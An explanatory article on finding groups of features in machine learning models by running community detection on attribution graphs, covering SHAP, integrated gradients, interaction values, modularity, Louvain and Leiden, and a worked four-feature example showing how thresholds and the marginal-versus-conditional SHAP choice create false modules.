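# Finding Feature Groups by Community Detection on Attribution Graphs

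## Attributions, feature graphs and community detection

Community detection on attribution graphs finds groups of features that act together in a machine learning model. A feature can be an input variable (such as a patient's age), a word in a prompt, an artificial neuron, or a direction in a network's internal activations. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one output of the model. Researchers compute attributions for many features and build a graph in which each node is a feature and each edge is weighted by the strength of the tie between two features. They then run an algorithm from network science that divides the graph into groups, or modules.

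An attribution method usually produces only a list of features with an attribution for each, which doesn't show whether the features interact. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a toy model of disease risk with two inputs, fever and cough. The model is a logical AND, so a patient with only one symptom has no higher a risk score than a patient with neither. The average risk score is 20, and a patient with both symptoms scores 80. The attributions divide the 60-point rise equally, 30 to fever and 30 to cough. A second model that adds 30 to the expected score for learning of a fever, whatever is known about the cough, and does the same for a cough would give this patient the same attributions.

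Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) make the same point in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* with a model of bike rentals. If wind affects the model's predictions more strongly at some temperatures than at others, the contributions of wind and temperature are entangled, and an analyst can't detect this from the attributions alone. Checking by hand is possible with two features but impractical with several hundred. In *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, Moradi (2025) argues for studying a level between the single feature and the whole model, to find which subsets of features regularly influence outcomes together and which are near-duplicates of one another.

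### Scoring one feature

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

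where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ runs over every subset that lacks $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when one knows only the values of the features in $S$. The intuition is that one reveals the features of an input in random order, and $\phi_i$ is the average jump in the expected output at the moment feature $i$ appears. In the AND model, revealing the fever first moves the expected score from 20 to 40. Revealing it after the cough moves the score from 40 to 80. The average of 20 and 40 is 30.

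An input's attributions plus the model's average output equal the model's output for that input. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive score has this property while also giving missing features zero and never lowering a feature's attribution when the model changes to depend on it more.

The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so exact computation is practical only for some types of model. For ensembles of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut that explains a model of 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Computing $f_x(S)$ also requires choosing what replaces the unknown features. Averaging over values that fit the known ones preserves the correlations in the data, but it can give credit to a variable the model never uses because that variable is correlated with one the model does use. Drawing the unknown values as if all features were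 independent avoids this, but it means running the model on combinations that may never occur.

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, where a gradient (the rate at which the output changes as one input changes) is cheap to compute. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

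$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The formula averages how strongly the output responds to feature $i$ along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the example, the feature changes by 2 and the average response is one half, so its attribution is the full 1. These attributions also add up, here to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

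Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both variables and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each variable half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A feature graph depends on which method is used, so two analysts who score the same model differently may get different groups.

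### Scoring a pair

An interaction value measures the part of an output that two features produce jointly. The SHAP version, which Lundberg and colleagues took from an existing index in game theory, is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{S} q_S\,\bigl[v_{ij} - v_i - v_j + v_0\bigr], \qquad q_S = \frac{1}{(M-1)\binom{M-2}{|S|}}$$

where $S$ now runs over every subset that lacks both features. For each $S$, $v_0$ is the expected output when one knows only the features in $S$, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the expected outputs when one also knows feature $i$ or feature $j$, and $v_{ij}$ is the expected output when one knows both. The weights $q_S$ add up to 1, so the sum is an average. The bracket is what the two features add together, minus what each adds without the other. The factor of one half splits the joint effect equally, so $\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji}$ and the whole effect is their sum. What remains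 of a feature's attribution after subtracting its interaction values is its main effect.

The bracket differs between the two disease models. For the AND model it is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, which puts 10 points on each side and leaves each symptom a main effect of 20. The main effects are not zero, even in a pure AND, because knowing of a fever makes the combination more likely. For the adding model the bracket is 80 − 50 − 50 + 20 = 0. For the minimum function it is 1, so the entire output is joint. Neither the list "1 and 0" nor the list "one half each" shows this.

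*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a later paper on the same technique, contrasts ordinary attribution, which produces a vector with one number per feature, with interaction values, which produce a matrix with one number per pair of features. This matrix is already a graph if we read each entry as the weight of an edge.

### The four steps

Moradi describes a general method for turning attribution scores into feature groups. Other researchers vary every step but keep much the same order.

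1. Score. Run an attribution method on $n$ inputs and store the results in a table with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Build edges. Compute a weight $W_{ij}$ for every pair of features.
3. Sparsify. Remove the weak edges, for example all those below a threshold, or all but the $k$ strongest at each node. A stricter rule keeps an edge only if each of its two nodes is among the other's $k$ strongest neighbours.
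4. Divide. Run a community detection algorithm on what is left.

Sparsification is needed because almost any two features have some similarity, so the full graph connects nearly every pair. The threshold determines which edges the algorithm can use, and it also affects the quality score of the resulting division. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) wrote that she knew of no theoretical results on how the choice of graph affects the groups found.

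### Three kinds of edge

The word "edge" covers three different quantities in this literature, and they support different conclusions.

Co-attribution is the similarity of two features' attributions across many inputs. Moradi, who calls it co-influence, uses as a default the cosine between two columns of the attribution table after dropping the signs:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s |\phi_i^{(s)}|\,|\phi_j^{(s)}|}{\sqrt{\sum_s (\phi_i^{(s)})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (\phi_j^{(s)})^2}}$$

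with $s$ counting the inputs. The weight is high when the two features tend to matter for the same inputs. An alternative is the ordinary correlation of the two columns, which keeps the signs and so can be negative when one feature pushes the output up while the other pushes it down.

Co-attribution takes little compute because it needs only single-feature scores, but its edge weights alone cannot show whether two features interact or are merely correlated in the data. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of a feature is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its distance from the average. Analysts often apply the same formula to data whose inputs are correlated. The correlation between two columns of attributions is then the correlation between the two input variables, with its sign reversed if the weights have opposite signs. The features in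 such a graph do not interact, and an analyst could have drawn it from the data without examining the model. A real interaction also raises co-attribution, because SHAP splits every joint effect equally between the two columns.

Interaction edges avoid the confusion by using the interaction value itself. One can average the size of $\Phi_{ij}$ over many inputs or draw a separate graph for a single prediction. Butler and colleagues stress that interaction here means how the model combines two variables, not whether they are correlated in the data. They compute edges by applying integrated gradients twice, once for each feature in the pair. They tested this on a function of eight random inputs that contains three products. One product multiplies the first three inputs, another multiplies $x_5$ by $x_6$, and the last multiplies $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$. The function also adds $x_4$ and $x_5$ on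 their own. They fitted a statistical model to 500 noisy samples of the function, and the pairwise scores agreed with its products. The example also shows a difficulty that no edge rule removes. Because $x_6$ appears in two products, an algorithm that puts every feature in exactly one module has to merge the two products or split one of them.

Influence edges connect components inside a network. These components may be neurons, but one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many features match something a person can name, such as a place or a grammatical form. The match is imperfect, and the SAE does not reproduce the original activations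 exactly.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build graphs of this sort for language models, using transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on the prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear connection between them, with the model's attention patterns held fixed. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. These edges have a direction, and they describe one prompt. They also describe a stand-in for the model, in which the transcoders replace some of its layers.

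Even after pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group nodes by hand into supernodes. In a prompt where the model had to form the acronym of a made-up institution, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter mattered in this prompt and all three drove the same later features. They also tried automatic clustering, including clustering on the graph's edges, but found no method that covered every grouping they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that grouping is still manual by default, and uses a language model to do it instead. *ADAG*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), replaces the manual step with a similarity score between neurons, based on which words drive each neuron and which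 outputs it affects.

Running community detection directly on influence edges requires care. Newman warns in *Analysis of weighted networks* that not every kind of edge weight is suitable for finding communities. Air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, but the cities are neither close nor similar. Similarly, a strong edge from a "digital" feature to a feature for saying D marks a step in a computation. A module built from such edges tends to group features along a stretch of pathway, whereas a hand-made supernode groups features with the same role. Either grouping may be useful, but for different purposes.

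### Dividing the graph

Most of the algorithms need a definition of a good division. Counting the edges between groups is no use by itself, because putting every node into one group leaves no edges between groups at all. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, asks for fewer edges between groups than chance would produce. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, had proposed a measure for this, now standard under the name modularity. For a graph with weights it is

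$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( W_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

In this formula

- $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between features $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is none
- $k_i$ is the sum of the weights of all edges at feature $i$, and $k_j$ the same for $j$
- $m$ is the total edge weight in the graph, so that $2m$ is the sum of all the $k_i$
- $c_i$ is the module that contains feature $i$
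- $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same module and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a module count.

The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the expected weight between the two features if edges were placed at random while every node kept its total weight. Suppose $k_i = 4$, $k_j = 3$ and $2m = 24$. The expected weight is 0.5, so an actual edge of weight 1 favours putting the two features in the same module, and an edge of weight 0.2 counts against it. A $Q$ of zero means that modules contain no more internal weight than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. Newman's rule of thumb was that values around 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division. The formula assumes that no weight is negative, so researchers with signed co-attributions have to drop the signs or treat positive and negative edges separately.

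Finding the division with the highest $Q$ exactly is too hard on large graphs. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node in its own module. It visits the nodes in turn and moves each one to the neighbouring module that raises $Q$ most, if any move raises it. When no single move helps, it collapses each module into one node, adds up the edges between them, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The algorithm is very fast, but the result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes.

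Louvain can also produce disconnected modules, as *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) showed. When a node that bridges two halves of a module moves elsewhere, it may leave the halves with no connection between them. Once Louvain has collapsed that module into a single node, it cannot split the module again. In their experiments, up to 25% of the modules were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Before the collapse, their Leiden algorithm rebuilds each module from single nodes, merging only those with good connections, so that a module can break into parts. They proved that Leiden's modules are always connected.

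Both algorithms accept a resolution parameter, $\gamma$, which multiplies the expected weight, so that the bracket in $Q$ becomes $W_{ij} - \gamma k_i k_j / 2m$. With a higher $\gamma$, a pair needs a larger weight to count in favour of a shared module, so the graph breaks into more and smaller modules. According to *Community detection in networks* (2016), the right value can't be chosen in advance because the group sizes are rarely known. It suggests trying a range of values and looking for those at which repeated runs agree. At the standard setting of 1, modularity can merge small groups that are really distinct.

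Spectral clustering takes another route. From the edge weights one forms a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, in which $D$ has the node totals $k_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any assignment of a number $f_i$ to each node,

$$f^{\top} L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

which is small when strongly tied nodes have nearly equal numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are assignments of this sort. One takes the first $k$ of them, so that each node has $k$ coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, on the resulting points. If the graph consists of $k$ separate pieces, the eigenvectors identify them exactly. In practice most people use a version that also corrects for the node totals.

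The user has to choose $k$, and the method returns $k$ groups even if the graph has none. With modularity, the undivided graph can score at least as high as any division. This is an advantage for feature graphs, because nobody knows beforehand whether a model's features form groups.

### Two claims about a module

A researcher can make two different claims about a module. The weaker claim is that the module summarises the scores, meaning that its features have similar attributions or large interaction values and can be reported as a unit. Evidence for this claim comes from the scores themselves. The same groups should reappear when the researcher resamples the data or changes the attribution method, and the procedure should do clearly worse on a randomised graph.

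The stronger claim is that the module's components together carry out some part of the model's computation. Agreement among scores, however strong, does not establish this. Moradi states that modules imply statistical associations, not mechanisms, and that causal claims need follow-up interventions. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or zeroing the module and measuring what changes.

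Ameisen and colleagues did this for a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. Their graph had two main paths to the answer "basketball", one through features for Jordan and one through features for sport. Suppressing either supernode in the underlying model weakened the answer considerably but changed the other supernode much less. We would expect this result if the two groups work in parallel, but we could not have obtained it from the scores alone.

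## A four-feature model with a known answer

For a trained model, nobody knows the true groups in advance. A model written by hand avoids this difficulty, because its formula shows which features it combines. Take

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 x_4$$

where all four inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and the others are independent of them and of each other. Features here are input variables.

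The model multiplies $x_3$ by $x_4$ but only adds $x_1$ and $x_2$. An analyst looking for features that the model combines should therefore find $x_3$ and $x_4$ in one module and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each in a module of its own. The figures below are exact averages over the whole input distribution, so they have no sampling noise.

### Two versions of SHAP

The two ways of filling in unknown features define two versions of SHAP. Marginal SHAP draws their values independently of the known features, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. Some papers call these interventional and observational SHAP. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

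We can derive the marginal attributions by revealing the features one at a time. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. Revealing $x_1$ replaces its average of 0 with its actual value, so the expected output changes by $x_1$ whatever else is known, and the same goes for $x_2$. Revealing $x_3$ before $x_4$ changes nothing, because the average of $x_4$ is 0 and the expected product stays at 0. Revealing $x_3$ after $x_4$ moves the expected output by $x_3x_4$. Each order occurs half the time, so

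$$\phi_1 = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = x_2, \qquad \phi_3 = \phi_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_3x_4$$

These add up to $f(x)$, as they should.

### Co-attribution of the six pairs

Moradi's cosine of attribution magnitudes, written with averages over inputs instead of sums, is the average of $|\phi_i \phi_j|$ divided by the product of the root mean squares of $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$.

- For $x_3$ and $x_4$ the two columns of attributions are identical, so the cosine is 1.
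- For $x_1$ and $x_2$ we need the average of $|x_1x_2|$. For two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, this is $\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho \arcsin \rho\right)$. At $\rho = 0.8$ it equals $0.637 \times (0.6 + 0.742)$, or about 0.85.
- For the four cross pairs, such as $x_1$ and $x_3$, the columns are independent and the average of the product is the product of the averages. The average of $|x_1|$ is 0.80 and the average of $|x_3x_4|$ is 0.64, which gives about 0.51. The factor of one half in $\phi_3$ cancels.

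Unrelated features can score 0.51 because magnitudes are never negative, so their cosine is zero only if the two features never matter for the same input. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, the formula with $\rho = 0$ would still give $2/\pi$, about 0.64, so most of this pair's score of 0.85 does not depend on correlation.

This baseline also differs from pair to pair. For independent columns the cosine is $r_i r_j$, where $r_i$ is the average size of $\phi_i$ divided by its root mean square. The ratio is 0.80 for a normal variable, 0.64 for a product of two independent ones, and higher for attributions of nearly constant size. If a linear model has two independent binary inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, each attribution is always plus or minus half the input's weight, so the two features have a cosine of exactly 1. This is the same score as $x_3$ and $x_4$, which do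 interact. Two independent binary inputs that each equal 1 in 10% of rows would score only 0.36. In a table that mixes binary and continuous columns, a raw cosine of 0.7 can therefore be far above chance for one pair and below it for another.

Using the ordinary correlation of the two columns removes the baseline. The cross pairs then score 0, and so would $x_1$ and $x_2$ if they were independent. But their actual correlation is 0.8, and because their attributions are the inputs themselves, the edge between them also has a weight of 0.8. Correlating the magnitudes instead lowers this weight to 0.60 but still doesn't remove the edge.

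### The interaction graph

For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the bracket in the interaction value, $v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_0$, is $(x_1 + x_2) - x_1 - x_2 + 0 = 0$. The cross pairs also give zero. For $x_3$ and $x_4$, neither feature changes the expected output without the other, so the bracket is $x_3x_4$. SHAP splits this equally between $\Phi_{34}$ and $\Phi_{43}$, so $\Phi_{34} = \frac{1}{2}x_3x_4$, with an average absolute value of $1/\pi$, about 0.32.

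The interaction graph therefore has a single edge, between $x_3$ and $x_4$, which is the right answer. The co-attribution graph, built from the same model with the same version of SHAP, has a second strong edge between $x_1$ and $x_2$ that reflects a property of the data.

### What the threshold does

The next step is to divide the co-attribution graph. Its total edge weight is $m = 0.854 + 1 + 4 \times 0.508 = 3.89$. The node totals are 1.87 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 2.02 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The expected share of weight inside modules is the sum of the squares of their shares of the node totals, so the division into $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$ has

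$$Q = \frac{0.854 + 1}{3.89} - \left(0.481^2 + 0.519^2\right) = 0.477 - 0.501 \approx -0.02$$

Leaving all four features in one group gives $Q = 0$, and every other division scores below zero, so an algorithm that maximises modularity would return one group.

This happens because even the cross edges are heavier than expected. The expected weight between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is $1.87 \times 2.02 / 7.77 = 0.485$, slightly less than the actual 0.508, so the pair counts in favour of a shared module. The expected weight between different nodes is a little too low because random placement can join a node to itself, and the graph has no such edges. Self-edges account for about a quarter of the expected weight with four nodes of similar total weight, but would account for only about 1% with a hundred, so this effect fades in larger graphs.

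Removing weak edges changes the result, as the following table shows.

| Edges removed | Edges left | Modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | One group of four | 0 |
| Below 0.6 | $x_1$–$x_2$ and $x_3$–$x_4$ | $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_3,x_4\}$ | 0.50 |
| Below 0.9 | $x_3$–$x_4$ | $\{x_3,x_4\}$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone | 0 |

The attributions are the same in all three rows, so the groups differ only because of the threshold the analyst chose. Any threshold between 0.51 and 0.85 produces the groups in the middle row, as does keeping an edge only if each node is the other's nearest neighbour.

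Tuning the threshold to maximise the modularity score $Q$ would select the wrong graph. The middle row has a $Q$ of 0.50, which is well above the 0.3 that Newman took as a sign of good structure and almost the maximum for two modules. The last row has the correct modules but a $Q$ of 0, because all the remaining weight lies in one module, where random placement would also put it.

A threshold of 0.6 is also below the baseline of 0.64 for two independent normal features in a linear model. If we set the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero, their edge remains after thresholding and the algorithm still returns $\{x_1, x_2\}$ as a module, with a $Q$ of 0.48. This module would reflect neither the model nor the data. To estimate the baseline for every pair before choosing a threshold, one can shuffle each column of the attribution table separately and recompute the cosines. In this example,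 shuffling would reveal that the module is false if the inputs were independent, but not if their correlation were 0.8, because the cosine of 0.85 is above chance.

Changing the resolution parameter instead of cutting edges gives a similar result. On the full graph, values between about 1.05 and 1.90 give the two pairs. The correct division is best only between about 1.90 and 1.91, and above that each feature forms its own group. Using column correlations as edges removes the need for a threshold, but the graph still consists of the same two pairs, with a $Q$ of 0.49.

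### The same model under conditional SHAP

Now suppose that we draw absent features given those present. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are affected. Learning $x_1$ now also tells us that $x_2$ is probably near $0.8x_1$, so the expected output moves to $1.8x_1$. Learning $x_1$ after $x_2$ moves it from $1.8x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$, a change of $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. The average of the two changes is

$$\phi_1 = 1.4x_1 - 0.4x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 1.4x_2 - 0.4x_1$$

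This agrees with the general formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) for two correlated features in a linear model. The two attributions still add up to $x_1 + x_2$.

Accounting for the correlation makes the two columns less similar, because each attribution now subtracts part of the other input. Their correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.47, and the cosine of their magnitudes drops from 0.85 to 0.71. The cross pairs stay at 0.51, so a cut at 0.6 produces the same two modules as before.

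The interaction graph changes more. The bracket for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is now

$$(x_1 + x_2) - 1.8x_1 - 1.8x_2 + 0 = -0.8(x_1 + x_2)$$

The same term follows from a table of effects for a linear function of two correlated normal inputs in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024). The interaction there is zero under the marginal rule and non-zero under the conditional one. Half of the bracket goes to each feature, so $\Phi_{12} = -0.4(x_1 + x_2)$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3.6, so the average size of $\Phi_{12}$ is $0.4 \times 0.80 \times \sqrt{3.6}$, about 0.61. The true interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$ is still 0.32.

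| Edge weight | $x_1$–$x_2$ | $x_3$–$x_4$ | Each cross pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-attribution, marginal | 0.85 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Co-attribution, conditional | 0.71 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Interaction, marginal | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Interaction, conditional | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0 |

No threshold can fix the conditional interaction graph, because any threshold that removes the false edge also removes the weaker true edge. The false edge becomes heavier than that true edge once the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds about 0.47, which is not unusual in real tables. Without a threshold, the partition into the two pairs has a $Q$ of 0.45.

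The negative term, −1.6, measures the overlap in the information the two features carry. At the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, either feature alone raises the expected output to 1.8, but both together raise it only to 2. The single-feature attributions do not reveal this overlap, because at this input each is 1 under both versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the conditional attribution into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between inputs. At this input, its formula attributes 0.4 of each feature's 1 to dependence.

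Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, distinguish this kind of redundancy from synergy, where two features contribute more together than separately. They use the covariance between the joint term and the model's output, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. In our example the covariance is +1 for $x_3x_4$ and −2.88 for $-0.8(x_1 + x_2)$, so the test classifies both pairs correctly. A graph that averages the size of each interaction discards this sign. Enouen and Liu also prove that SHAP values by themselves cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy.

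Two features can also interact and be correlated at the same time, and the two effects can cancel. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024), which studies how well features predict a target, gives an example. The target is $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt{6}\,x_1x_2$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Each input then explains exactly half of the target's variance and the two together explain all of it, just as if the inputs were independent and the product were absent. So if edges are scored by predictive power, two related features can have no edge between them.

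### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP arose before either was applied to feature graphs. SHAP was originally defined with conditional averages, but its software approximated them with marginal draws because conditional averages are hard to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is the right quantity to compute. Its example is a model $f = x_1$ with a second input that always equals the first. Conditional SHAP gives the unused input half of the credit, while marginal SHAP gives it none. The paper treats the model's inputs as causes of its output, so finding an input's effect means setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs as they were, which is what a marginal draw does.

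Rozenfeld extends the causal argument by showing that, for two features, the conditional value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and that $x_2$ causes $x_1$, though neither has to be true. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to data with four inputs, where every pair had a correlation of 0.9 and one input had no influence on the target. When they measured each input's effect with no other input known, the conditional rule made the irrelevant input look as important as the other three.

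The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it creates unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld favours marginal draws but gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In our model, when $x_1 = 2$, marginal draws of $x_2$ are negative half the time, but in the data only about 0.4% of inputs with $x_1 = 2$ have a negative $x_2$. These unrealistic inputs do no harm here because we know the formula everywhere. A trained model may behave arbitrarily on such inputs, and marginal attributions depend on that behaviour.

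This dependence also makes marginal SHAP open to manipulation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for all realistic inputs. Researchers changed the models' outputs only for unrealistic inputs, and the sensitive feature's attribution vanished. Conditional SHAP resists this because, as *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out, it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ would give the same outputs on the data. Conditional SHAP would give both features the attribution $x_1$ in either model, while marginal SHAP would give $x_2$ zero attribution in the second.

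Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each purpose. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. Marginal rankings lowered the predicted risk far more, because conditional rankings used some of the changes on features that the model hardly used. They then took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes.

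If the groups should describe how a model combines its features, the loan case is the closer parallel and marginal interaction values are the better choice. The aim is then to recover the model's algebra, although Enouen and Liu object that marginal values overemphasise it at the expense of the data's statistics. Conditional values suit a search for features that could replace one another, but they are harder to estimate, particularly where they differ most from marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports a simulation in which 95% confidence intervals contained the true conditional importance of two correlated features only 77% and 70% of the time.

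The choice also affects grouping methods that do not use community detection. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, test whether the value of two sets of features together equals the sum of their separate values, and merge the sets if it does not. In their example $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, which is nearly the same as ours, comparison with a fixed baseline input groups $x_2$ with $x_3$. In a second example, $x_1 + x_3$ with $x_2$ always equal to $x_3$, the conditional rule groups $x_2$ with $x_3$ although the model never uses $x_2$. On our four features, the fixed-baseline rule would return only $\{x_3, x_4\}$ as a group, and the conditional rule would add $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Sivill and Flach regard both kinds of group as legitimate, which is reasonable as long as the analyst reports which rule produced them.

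Ablation can check a suspected module, but we must again choose what values replace the removed features. If we set features to their average of 0, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together changes the output by exactly the sum of the separate changes, so they do not interact. Removing $x_3$ and $x_4$ together changes it by $x_3x_4$, which is half the sum of the separate changes, so these two features interact. If we instead replace each removed feature with its expected value given those that remain, the separate changes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to $0.2(x_1 + x_2)$, while removing both changes the output by $x_1 + x_2$. The joint change is five times the sum, so ablation again shows a false interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

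## Networks with known groups, and what modularity makes of them

Network scientists test community detection on graphs they build themselves, so they know the true groups. The edges are correct by construction, so any wrong group comes from the method that divided the graph. In the graphs below, every edge has weight 1 unless stated otherwise, so a node's total edge weight is its number of edges, or degree.

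### Random graphs

If every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, there are no groups to find. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that the best division of such a graph can still have a high modularity. Their example has 200 nodes and an edge probability of 0.02, which gives about 400 edges. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the edges, about 8 edges fall inside each group and $Q$ is close to zero. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 edges inside each group, or 252 in all. Chance would put a seventh of the edges inside groups, so

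$$Q = \frac{252}{400} - \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.49$$

This modularity is well above Newman's rule of thumb of 0.3. The expected weight in the formula for $Q$ is right for a division chosen in advance, but the algorithm chooses its division after seeing the edges. Peixoto (2021) compares this to data dredging, in which a researcher tries many hypotheses on the same data and reports the one that looks significant. In one of Peixoto's examples, maximising modularity produces 15 groups in a network of 1,000 nodes, each with five random neighbours.

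Guimerà and colleagues also give an approximate formula for a random graph with $V$ nodes and an average degree of $\bar{k}$:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{V}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{\bar{k}}\right)^{2/3}$$

For their example it gives 0.54, slightly more than the direct calculation. For 100 features it gives 0.27 with ten neighbours each and 0.50 with four. Removing edges therefore raises $Q$ even when there are no groups, which is another reason not to choose a threshold by its modularity score.

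The usual correction is to compare $Q$ with a null model. One rewires the graph at random many times while keeping every node's degree, runs the same algorithm on each version, and checks whether the original $Q$ exceeds nearly all of the rewired graphs' values. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* shows that the modularity of random graphs scales with the average of $\sqrt{k_i}$ divided by the average of $k_i$, which gives a quick estimate without rewiring. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, point out that raw scores from different graphs are not comparable, because the maximum $Q$ tends to rise with the number of nodes and modules.

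A maximum $Q$ significantly higher than the null model's shows that a graph is not random, but it doesn't show that the modules are real. Peixoto took a random graph and added a few edges so that six of its nodes were all connected to one another. The maximum $Q$ was then significantly higher than for random graphs. The best division roughly recovered the six nodes, but it also contained seven groups in the part of the graph that was still random.

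### The ring of cliques

A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, arranged 30 cliques of five nodes in a ring, with a single edge between neighbouring cliques. The obvious groups are the 30 cliques, and this division has a $Q$ of 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises $Q$ to 0.888, so an algorithm that finds the maximum $Q$ will return the wrong groups.

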